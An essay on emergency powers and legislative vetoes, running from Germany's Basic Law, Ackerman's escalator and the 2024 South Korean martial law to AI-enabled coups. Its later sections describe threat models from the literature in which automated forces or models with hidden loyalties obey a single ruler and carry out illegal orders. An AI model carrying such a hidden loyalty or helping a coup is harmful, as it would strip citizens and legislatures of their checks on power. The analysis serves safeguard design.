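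Articles 115a to 115l of Germany's Basic Law cover a "state of defence", meaning an armed attack on the country or the imminent threat of one. The Bundestag declares it at the government's request, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments. The declaration needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, and if its term would expire, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends.

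If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee can act for both chambers. It has 48 members: 32 from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one from each of the 16 states. National ministers cannot represent the Bundestag on it, and the state members vote without instructions from their governments, unlike the Reichsrat members of 1933. The committee may pass laws, but it may not amend, repeal or suspend any part of the constitution. Its laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can repeal them earlier and end the state of defence at any time.

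A government could try to create the obstacle itself by keeping the Bundestag from meeting, but two thirds of the committee would still have to agree that the Bundestag could not meet. If all 48 members voted, 17 could block that finding, and the opposition parties and the states would normally have more than 17 members between them.

Article 87a of Germany's Basic Law lets the government use soldiers against organized armed insurgents inside the country, but it must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. The US Congress lost this kind of power, a veto that doesn't need the president's signature, in *Chadha*. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well the rules would work during an attack.

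### Renewal by rising majorities

A renewal vote restrains a government only if the government might lose it. Turkey's parliament, where the governing party held a majority, extended the country's state of emergency seven times. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder to pass than the last. He was writing about terrorism, which in his view can kill many people without threatening to replace the government. He thought the lasting danger was that frightened legislators would leave the emergency powers in place.

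Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A majority vote could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further extension would last two months, with the first needing 60 per cent, the second 70 per cent, and all later ones 80 per cent. The table applies these thresholds to a chamber of 300 seats. The last two columns show how many opposition votes a united government would need if it held 160 seats and if it held 204, the 68 per cent share that Orbán's party won in 2010.

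| Vote | Yes votes needed | Members who can end the emergency | Opposition votes needed, 160 seats | Opposition votes needed, 204 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (majority) | 151 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (60 per cent) | 180 | 121 | 20 | 0 |
| Third (70 per cent) | 210 | 91 | 50 | 6 |
| Fourth and later (80 per cent) | 240 | 61 | 80 | 36 |

A government with 160 seats could sustain an emergency against a united opposition for about three and a half months, and one with 204 seats for about five and a half. Ackerman expected members to use the early votes as political cover, because someone who had twice supported the emergency could vote no the third time without looking soft on terrorism.

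He also tried to stop governments from letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. After an emergency ended, the threshold would fall only gradually, on the same schedule by which it had risen. To give the minority the information it needed to judge an emergency, opposition parties would hold a majority on the oversight committees, which would see all the government's documents.

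The escalator has two weak points. The first is how the majorities are calculated, which has to be as shares of all seats. If they were shares of members present, the government with 204 seats could reach 80 per cent alone by keeping 45 of its 96 opponents out of the chamber. The second is the amendment rule. Where two thirds can amend the constitution, that government has the 200 votes needed to delete the escalator before the third vote, although it lacks the 210 needed to win that vote. A ban on constitutional amendments during an emergency would help, but a government that planned ahead could delete the escalator before the emergency began.

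Other lawyers objected to the whole approach. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) were wary of the common talk after 2001 of setting the Constitution aside in emergencies. Ackerman admitted that officials might declare more emergencies once they had a procedure for it, but he thought attacks would now come too often for countries to improvise a response each time.

A strict emergency clause protects the legislature only if the executive has no easier law to use. Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister renew it month by month without a vote, and kept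 it in place for two years.

### What constitutions contain

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, compared the emergency provisions of 351 current and former constitutions. They scored each text on six points:

- who may declare an emergency
- who must approve it
- what events justify it
- whether the executive may dissolve the legislature
- whether it may suspend basic rights
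- whether it may censor the media or seize property

They weighted the six scores equally and combined them into an index that runs from 0, for the tightest limits, to 1, for none.

About nine in ten countries have emergency provisions. Protection for legislatures has become more common. In 1979, 3.9 per cent of emergency provisions ruled out dissolving the legislature, and 15 per cent did in 2017. Over the same period, the share of constitutions that set a time limit and require the legislature to approve extensions rose from just under 19 per cent to 35.9 per cent. But power to declare an emergency has become more concentrated. The head of state held it in 59 per cent of countries with emergency provisions in 1950 and in 81 per cent in 2017.

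Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so the text of an emergency clause is weak evidence of the kind of government that uses it. Some recent constitutions score much higher, including Guinea's (2010) at 0.66 and Hungary's (2011) at 0.71.

The two economists also studied the effects of emergency powers during natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After adjusting for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They interpret this as evidence that governments use disasters for other purposes. But whether a government had declared an emergency made no measurable difference to deaths, so it is harder to blame the powers themselves. Countries with permissive constitutions may differ in other ways that increase deaths.

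The index covers only constitutional text, so it misses statutes like South Africa's disaster law and governments that ignore the constitution. It does not score time limits or renewal votes, so it cannot show whether automatic expiry or rising majorities for renewal work. The analysis also sorts constitutions into families, and these can mislead. It puts Hungary's 2011 constitution, one of the most permissive by the index, in a group labelled "strong legislature", which Bjørnskov and Voigt acknowledge is less clearly defined than most of the others.

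### Wartime Britain

Britain had no constitutional text of this kind in 1939, and its parliament granted powers that the German articles would forbid. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of August 1939 let the government make any regulation it thought necessary or expedient for public safety and the war, even one that overrode an Act of Parliament. In May 1940 another act, which both houses passed in one day, let the government require people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal.

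The 1939 act expired after a year unless both houses asked to extend it for another, and either house could annul a regulation. In October 1939 MPs attacked a regulation that allowed detention without trial, and the government replaced it with a narrower one. The following May, the government's majority fell to 81 in the vote after a debate on the failed campaign in Norway. Neville Chamberlain resigned as prime minister two days later, so the Commons had in effect changed who held the emergency powers.

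Parliament also extended its own term a year at a time, and no general election took place until July 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill's Conservatives from office. The 1939 act lapsed in February 1946. Other laws kept some economic controls in place for years, and food rationing lasted until 1954.

The formal limits were weak because a sovereign parliament could have renewed the act forever. Britain's Parliament probably recovered its powers less because of those limits than because the Commons never stopped sitting, ministers from all the main parties shared power from 1940, and the war had a clear end.

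### Ukraine's 90-day votes

Ukraine's president imposed martial law when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and parliament has extended it for short periods ever since. On 26 October 2026, parliament extended it until 29 January 2027 with 293 votes. UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026) counts this as the 21st such vote. General mobilization needs a separate extension, which got 281 votes. Censor.NET's *Rada extended general mobilization for another 90 days* (2026) reports that the president submitted that bill, the committee cleared it and the chamber passed it on the same day.

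Ukraine's votes to extend martial law can look like a formality. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in December 2025 that martial law could end only once Ukraine had effective security guarantees, according to Gândul's *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea generală până în ianuarie 2027* (2026). Members of parliament also have a personal stake, because Ukraine holds no national elections under martial law, so the parliament elected in 2019 lengthens its own term with each extension.

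Still, Ackerman's escalator would have ended Ukraine's martial law with Russian troops inside the country if its 70 per cent step were counted over all 450 seats in the constitution, many of them now empty. That step would need 315 votes. October's extension would have fallen 22 votes short, and July's, which received 313 votes according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine extends martial law until January 29, 2027* (2026), would have fallen two short. Ackerman designed his rule for terrorist attacks, not invasions, so a constitution that adopted it would need a separate rule for war, and somebody would have to decide which rule applied.

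### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's constitution does not let the president dissolve the National Assembly. Its martial law clause lets him take special measures affecting the press, public assembly, the executive and the courts, but does not mention the legislature. He must notify the Assembly without delay when he declares martial law, and must lift it if 151 members demand it.

The Cabinet, which has to deliberate before a declaration, should have been the first check. Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly beforehand and, according to several of them, told them his decision. He notified nine others too late or not at all (Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). As soon as enough ministers had arrived for a quorum, he went on television to make the declaration. The Supreme Court later found that the meeting was little more than a formality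 and could not have constrained him, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a speech at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing "anti-state forces" of paralysing the country. The opposition held 192 of the National Assembly's 300 seats. A decree issued in the martial law commander's name then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own, and placed the media under military control. The constitution did not authorise the ban on the Assembly.

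Armed soldiers and police surrounded the compound. Crowds gathered outside, and members pushed through the cordon or climbed the fence, as the speaker, Woo Won-shik, did. Special forces broke windows to enter the main building while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. The demand passed by 190 votes to 0 at about one in the morning, and soldiers began to leave. Yoon did not announce he would comply until about half past four. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *Rival parties trade barbs on 2nd anniv. of martial law declaration* (2026).

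The troops could have prevented the vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not carry out the order, and Yoon denied giving it. Many soldiers learned where they were going only on the way, and in the corridors they avoided using their weapons on civilians.

### Trials and reforms

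In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and a ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for bypassing the Cabinet and partly for using his guards to resist arrest.

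The case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, has been less clear-cut. A court sentenced Han to 23 years for his part in the declaration, and an appeals court reduced the term to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of the conviction by nine votes to three, because prosecutors had not proved that he called ministers together to help Yoon. Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that the same ruling declared martial law unconstitutional and illegal. Turkey's decrees gave immunity to officials who carried out the government's orders after the 2016 coup attempt, but South Korean officials now have to weigh the risk of prison before they help with an unlawful emergency.

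In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from obstructing its members or entering its grounds without the speaker's permission. The constitution has been harder to change. The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung was still promising institutional safeguards, including a constitutional revision, on the second anniversary of martial law. An amendment needs 200 votes in the Assembly and then a referendum. Yoon's former party, the People Power Party, won 108 seats in 2024, enough to block an amendment, and its leaders skipped the anniversary ceremony.

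### The rule and the soldiers

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said that members of the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The court had a reason to stress this, since Yoon's lawyers argued that the small scale of the operation proved he had meant no harm. But the chronology supports the court. Until one in the morning, the rule had no effect by itself, because 151 members first had to get into a hall that soldiers were willing to empty.

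The rule mattered most because of what it let members and soldiers do. It gave 190 members a single vote to win, with no need for a bill, the president's signature or a court. Without it, martial law would have stayed in force even if troops hesitated, and the members could only have protested or begun an impeachment, which took until 14 December. The vote also gave officers a lawful reason to withdraw when many wanted one. When the US Congress told Trump in June 2026 to end the Iran war, its resolution had no comparable effect. The resolution's legal force was disputed, and the US forces involved were fighting abroad under a chain of command that rejected it.

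Neither the rule nor the soldiers' restraint would have been enough alone, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The result also depended on the April 2024 election, which gave the opposition enough seats to reach the required 151 votes without the eighteen members of Yoon's party who voted to lift martial law. If his party had held 150 seats, the demand could not have passed unless some of its members voted against him, whatever the soldiers did.

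## What changes when soldiers and police are automated

Every government in the earlier cases needed people to carry out its orders, and some worked hard to secure their obedience. Mussolini turned his party's squads into a state force, and Turkey's government purged its officers while promising immunity to those who had helped it. In Seoul, Yoon's plan failed partly because soldiers held back. People under orders can refuse, work slowly, warn the target or testify afterwards.

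This check often fails. In Schneider's view, German officials who would probably have resisted an open coup felt bound to obey once the Enabling Act had passed. The vote therefore transferred power and also settled for many officials whose orders they had to follow.

### Why machines might remove the check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would end a ruler's dependence on other people. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn. If robots and drones could fully replace soldiers, manufacturers could build the machines to obey one person, who would then need no human supporters to seize power. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' work. Control of a small part of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a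 few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, nobody is plotting at first. A military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out illegal orders in some situations. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to detect.

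They also expect advanced AI to help leaders find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. In 1933, Frick and Göring needed about two weeks of cabinet discussions to find the rule that made a walk-out useless.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to seize power. It argues that people keep states and economies working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because states and economies depend on human labour and thought. It also argues that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation.

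Automation could weaken legislatures' power as well as soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Rulers once needed parliaments to approve conscription, but an executive with automated forces would need no conscripts. It would still need money, so the legislature's power to refuse funds might outlast its other powers, though withholding funds would be less effective against cheap machines it had already paid for.

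Automation also reduces the number of people who could refuse. If an operation needs 500 soldiers and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. If five operators can run the same operation with machines, the chance that all of them obey is about 95 per cent. Real soldiers watch one another, so they tend to refuse in groups, and one refusal rarely stops an operation. But a leader can pick five loyal operators far more easily than 500 loyal soldiers.

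### Reasons for doubt

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the danger depends on AI much more capable than anything available when they wrote in April 2025. Armies and governments would also have to use it. Armies are buying more machines. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production in fiscal 2027. That request is weak evidence that forces without people are near, because a drone with a human pilot still has someone who can refuse an order.

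Machines can also keep better records than people. Yoon denied ordering special forces to drag members out of the Assembly, and a reliable log of commands could settle such a dispute. The prospect of exposure might deter some leaders. But a log helps only if someone outside the executive can read it and act on it. If a decree has already made the order lawful, a record of it won't be evidence of a crime.

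### American rules on military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon document, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also sets up a review process, but the executive can rescind the directive at will.

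On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write much of this into law. The bill would require that human operators can supervise a system, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

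The draft has support from both parties, since the Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the office that would test these systems.

If Congress enacted the rules, a president could no longer remove them alone, though a friendly Congress could repeal them for him. The rules would do less to protect legislative checks, because they cover the Defense Department and not the police. The commanders and operators who supervise the machines all answer to the president, and one of the standards the machines must meet is the department's own policy. None of the provisions the Arms Control Association describes gives Congress or a court a say over a particular use of force.

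The House passed its version of the defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*), so the committee's rules were still a proposal at the start of December.

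### Approval without control

Requiring a person to approve each use of force does not guarantee that the person controls it. The soldiers in Seoul could see the building and the civilians in front of them, but an operator with an approval button may see only what the system displays and have only seconds to decide.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour in the economy, because it will probably be too fast, large and complex. The same problem could arise with an automated force. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect people will eventually need help from trusted AI systems to judge what other AI systems are doing. The operator's decision would then depend on whoever built and controls the system providing that help.

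The monitoring data that the Senate draft requires would help with part of this. An approval step protects most when operators have time to think, information from outside the system, and some protection against being fired for saying no.

### Building refusal into the machine

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build law-following AI, which serves its principal (the person or body it acts for) only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. For high-stakes uses such as government, they want legislation to require AI systems to be designed to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

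The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes that field's premise that agents keep an independent duty to obey the law.

Part of the case for the proposal is that threats of punishment work poorly on software, whereas human officials may fear prosecution or a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. He can sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same and the state were immune from suit, he might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep AI systems out of certain government jobs unless the developers could demonstrate that the systems rigorously follow the law, just as the armed forces generally refuse to take convicted felons.

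O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems can already read laws in ordinary language with some reliability, so programmers may not have to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars often assumed they would. They argue that future systems should also be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any given set of constraints.

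More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several difficulties. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Someone has to decide whether the machine should read a statute literally or according to its purpose. An autonomous weapon that is too permissive will kill civilians, while one that is too cautious may leave its own side's soldiers exposed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not forbid conduct that becomes harmful only at a machine's speed or scale.

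Even an imperfect version could have helped in several of the earlier cases, because they included plainly illegal steps. Yoon's ban on the National Assembly's activities had no constitutional basis, and Fascist deputies kept the opposition out of the Italian Chamber by force before any vote to expel it. If the executive had needed law-following machines for those steps, it would have had to find another way to carry them out.

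### When the decree is the law

An enabling act could turn the same machines against the legislature. Suppose a parliament lets the cabinet make decrees that depart from the constitution, and the cabinet then cancels the opposition's seats and orders the police to keep the former members out of the building. A law-following police robot that would have refused to bar an elected member before the decree would now bar her, even if a police chief told it to let her in. Human officers might still let her through, even if they considered the decree valid.

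The robots would also adapt at once, because their designers want them to track changes in the law. They would behave much like the German officials Schneider described, but with no equivalent of the few who might have disobeyed.

This case undermines the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues give for preferring the law to values chosen by AI companies. They argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. In the United States, separate bodies with different electorates have to agree on a new law, and independent judges can review it. An enabling act lets the cabinet legislate without those bodies, and the executive may be able to avoid judicial review too. Its decrees are still legally valid, but they lack most of what made it reasonable to have machines obey the law. This limits the proposal but does not defeat it, because O'Keefe and colleagues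 do not claim that following the law will always be enough, and they leave room for AI systems to reason about morality.

A machine could instead check whether a decree is valid before enforcing it. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed systems that would predict how a court would rule. In Turkey in the summer of 2016, such a system might have determined from the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings that emergency decrees could not permanently reorganize the gendarmerie. But the court abandoned those rulings in October, and the system would then have had to comply with the decrees. This kind of check would therefore protect a legislature only while the courts also protected it.

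Designers could go further and have the machine check every new law against a list of principles that no law may override. A machine that applied the literal text of the Weimar constitution would have accepted the content of the 1933 act, in line with the dominant legal opinion of the time. One that applied the constitution's deeper purposes might have rejected it, as Schmitt's theory of 1928 would have required. But such a machine might also reject a legitimate reform, and unlike a constitutional court it would be armed. Whoever wrote the list would have power over elected parliaments.

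A more modest option is for military AI systems to sit out ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to the human military, a suggestion O'Keefe and colleagues quote from the forecast *AI 2027*. This works only while the human military is large enough to matter. The systems would also have to recognize the crisis, which can be hard. In 1933 some members of the Reichstag thought they were voting for another enabling act like the one of 1923.

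### Developers' own rules

AI companies also write rules for their models, some of which they publish as model specs. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, leading companies already instruct their AI agents to follow the law. That instruction covers illegal orders, but it does not settle what a model should do when a lawful order would destroy a check on the executive.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the gap with a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. The system follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out legal instructions that could later make a coup possible, such as an instruction to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models.

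They recommend that developers forbid models to assist with coups, as well as requiring them to follow the law. The added rule suits the problem better than requiring lawfulness alone, but its effect depends largely on what counts as a coup. Venezuela's outgoing Assembly broke no voting rule in December 2010 when it gave Chávez 18 months of decree power. A rule broad enough to cover that vote would let a company decide which lawful acts of a parliament its models may help carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues object that AI developers are too narrow a group to choose such values for everyone else.

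A company's rule also does little if the government insists on buying a model without it. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a popular president demands AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure from him, let the plan go ahead without any vote in the legislature.

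## Protecting a distributed veto over AI forces from lawful abolition

A veto over AI forces is only as secure as the easiest lawful way to remove it. If an ordinary statute creates the veto, a bare majority of the legislature can repeal it and hide the repeal in one clause of a long bill. In early December 2026, American party leaders were considering joining the annual defence bill to a funding bill that Congress had to pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Members who object to one clause of such a package may have to vote for it anyway.

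Besides repealing the veto, a government can change who sits in the institutions that hold it, persuade those institutions to consent in advance, or build a force that the rule does not cover. Blocking one of these routes does little good if another stays open.

### What researchers and legislators have proposed

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should command enough AI force to stage a coup. One option is to keep the existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of machines act together but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. Both methods fail if the executive can replace the officers, because several approvers whom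 one minister can dismiss provide only one check.

They also want the armed forces to buy from several suppliers, in case one has built a hidden loyalty into its machines. The suppliers must rely on different AI developers, or a single developer could subvert all their products.

This safeguard against a disloyal supplier also makes it easier to replace one that refuses an order. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems.

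Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits in August and lost the other in September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during operations, whatever its developer's motives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still challenging the ruling in November. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that no company can promise safe products if the Pentagon can exclude companies over any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

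One democratic objection to giving suppliers a veto is that nobody elected them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues for models that the state can replace, and for systems in which a model's output cannot trigger force by itself. Those measures protect the state from its suppliers, but citizens still need a public body that can check the state's use of force.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would give that role to the U.S. Congress. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with four exceptions (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). To field any other autonomous weapon, the defence secretary would have to send Congress a request, and Congress would have to enact a joint resolution naming the system and its missions. A committee could hold the resolution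 for only 20 days, the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours, and nobody could amend it. The approval would expire after three years.

The US Congress now usually needs two thirds of both houses to withdraw a war authorization. This bill would instead require the president to win a new majority every three years, and he would lose the weapon if Congress did nothing. Forethought suggests a similar expiry date for any AI project run by the government.

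Gillibrand's bill has several weaknesses. Like the Senate committee's draft rules, it leaves out the police, and a later majority could repeal it with the president's signature. It gives Congress a vote on fielding a weapon rather than on each use. The secretary may ask Congress to approve a whole "category of systems", and the operational limits would be in a classified annex, so voters could not check whether the military had exceeded them. Responsible Statecraft reported that arms control experts and advocates welcomed this bill and another like it, but that some warned the workarounds could make them ineffective.

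### Making abolition harder than use

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. The constitutional cases suggest ways to make this harder, but they all concern human soldiers and police, so applying them to AI forces is an inference.

The institutions that hold the veto should not be able to abolish it. Abolition could instead require a proposal from parliament, then a general election, then a referendum. Under such a rule, Venezuela's outgoing Assembly could not have given away its successor's power. The election and referendum protect the veto only if they are fair. Italy's government won the 1924 election with the help of violence and fraud, and Turkey's voters approved a stronger presidency during a state of emergency. Forbidding abolition referendums during an emergency would help, though a government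 that controls the news may not need an emergency to win.

Any vote to propose abolition should need a share of all seats, so that arresting opponents does not help the government. A government may instead add seats, as South Africa's did in 1955, so the clause also has to fix the size of the chamber.

A ban on transferring the veto would stop a holder from passing its vote to the cabinet. But the holder could still give up control by consenting in advance to every operation for the next five years. The ban therefore has to cover blanket consent too, by requiring each consent to name the force, the place and the dates.

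Authorizations should expire, so that inaction disables the force. A legislature could still renew them routinely, as the Turkish and Ukrainian parliaments did with emergency powers. The expiry also has to be built into the machines, because a drone will keep flying if its authorization lapses only on paper.

A waiting period gives members time to read a proposal and opponents time to organize, though a patient government can wait it out. French legislators in 1940 had one day with the text. The rule is useless if a chamber can waive it by the same vote that passes the bill, so it belongs in the protected clause with the others.

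All these rules need double entrenchment, so that nobody can remove them first and abolish the veto afterwards.

### Keys held by separate institutions

Cryptography could build the veto into the machines. In a simple design, every institution has a secret key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An operation would then go through these steps:

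1. The makers store the public keys of the executive and the three veto holders in a chip that controls each machine's weapons.
2. The executive writes an order that names the place, the purpose and the end date, and signs it.
3. Each veto holder that consents signs the same order.
4. The chip checks all four signatures and the date, and it unlocks the weapons only if everything matches.

An order also needs the executive's signature, so the veto holders can refuse a use of force but cannot start one. This addresses a danger raised by Davidson and colleagues, who warn that a committee that interpreted AI systems' rules could stage a coup itself if the systems fully deferred to it.

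*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes related software for military systems, which would record every approval against a named officer and produce signed proof that its built-in legal checks, or "legal interlocks", were in place. Two allied states would run the same version of each other's restrictions. Whoever issues the next version of such software can change what it checks, so the veto holders would have to sign updates as well as orders.

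The executive can defeat the keys by replacing the chip or by building new machines without one. Davidson and colleagues warn that a group of general-purpose robots could quickly become a military force, and that a factory for ordinary drones could switch to armed ones. They therefore want rules based on what machines and factories can do, whatever their official purpose. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that a later mismatch would reveal tampering. Each veto holder would need inspectors in the factories and depots to detect replaced chips and machines built without them.

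Keys therefore mainly give the other institutions time to notice and respond, up to a year if refitting or rebuilding a force takes that long. Keys cannot help if the holders lawfully vote to consent to everything, because the chip would then receive every signature it requires.

### How much independence is worth

A distributed veto relies on its holders not giving way together. Suppose a government asks for something it should not have, and each of three holders gives way with probability 0.2. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all three give way is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If one party controls all three, they decide as one, and the probability is 0.2, 25 times higher.

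| How the three holders are related | Probability that all three give way |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.008 |
| One party controls two, the third is independent | 0.04 |
| Legally separate, but subject to the same panics | about 0.075 |
| One party controls all three | 0.2 |

The third row assumes that one crisis in ten causes a panic in which each holder gives way with probability 0.9. In the other nine, each gives way with probability of about 0.12, which keeps the average at 0.2. Nearly all the risk comes from the panics. A fourth holder would lower the figure for independent holders to 0.0016, but the figure that includes panics only to about 0.066.

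The 0.2 is illustrative, since nobody can measure how likely a parliament or a court is to give way. Governments choose when to ask, so the real probability at that moment is probably higher than the average. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single number.

Party control can change the number of independent checks without any change in the law. In July 2026, the US House split mostly along party lines over its defence bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Republicans then controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, so if each had held a veto, there would have been little more than one independent veto on any question that divided the parties. Once Democrats take over Congress in January, it will be more independent of the president, but the two houses will still not be independent of each other.

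Designers can make the holders more independent of one another by giving them different electorates, terms and appointing bodies. They can also reserve seats for the opposition, as Bruce Ackerman proposed for committees that oversee emergencies. But no appointment rule can prevent a crisis from frightening all the holders at once.

### Testing a model scheme

Imagine a country with a parliament of 300 seats, a council elected by its regions and a constitutional court. The government may use AI forces inside the country only if all three consent to a named operation, for at most 30 days. The keys work as described above. Weakening the veto in any way takes 200 votes in parliament, then a general election, then a referendum. The governing party has 160 seats.

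*Exclusion.* The government arrests 60 opposition members to clear the way for abolition. If the rule counted only members present, 240 would remain and the party's 160 votes would be exactly two thirds. If it counts all seats, the party is still 40 votes short. But the party can consent to an operation without arresting anyone, because its 160 members are already a majority. Parliament's veto therefore gives very little protection against a majority government, and the council and the court have to provide it. Raising the threshold for consent to 60 per cent of all seats, or 180, would mean the government needed 20 opposition votes.

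*Panic.* After a terrorist attack, all three holders might quickly consent, as the US Congress did almost unanimously in 2001. Under the scheme, their consent expires after 30 days and they must decide again. They cannot abolish the veto that week, because an election has to come first. The scheme fails if the fear lasts long enough for the government to win both the election and the referendum, which could easily happen in a long war.

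*Successive small votes.* Suppose the government presses each of the three veto holders every year, and each independently gives way in any one year with probability 0.2. If all three must give way in the same year, the probability that this happens within ten years is about 0.08. If each surrender is permanent, the government can win them one at a time, and the probability rises to 0.71. Consent should therefore expire, so that a holder that has given way gets its veto back automatically.

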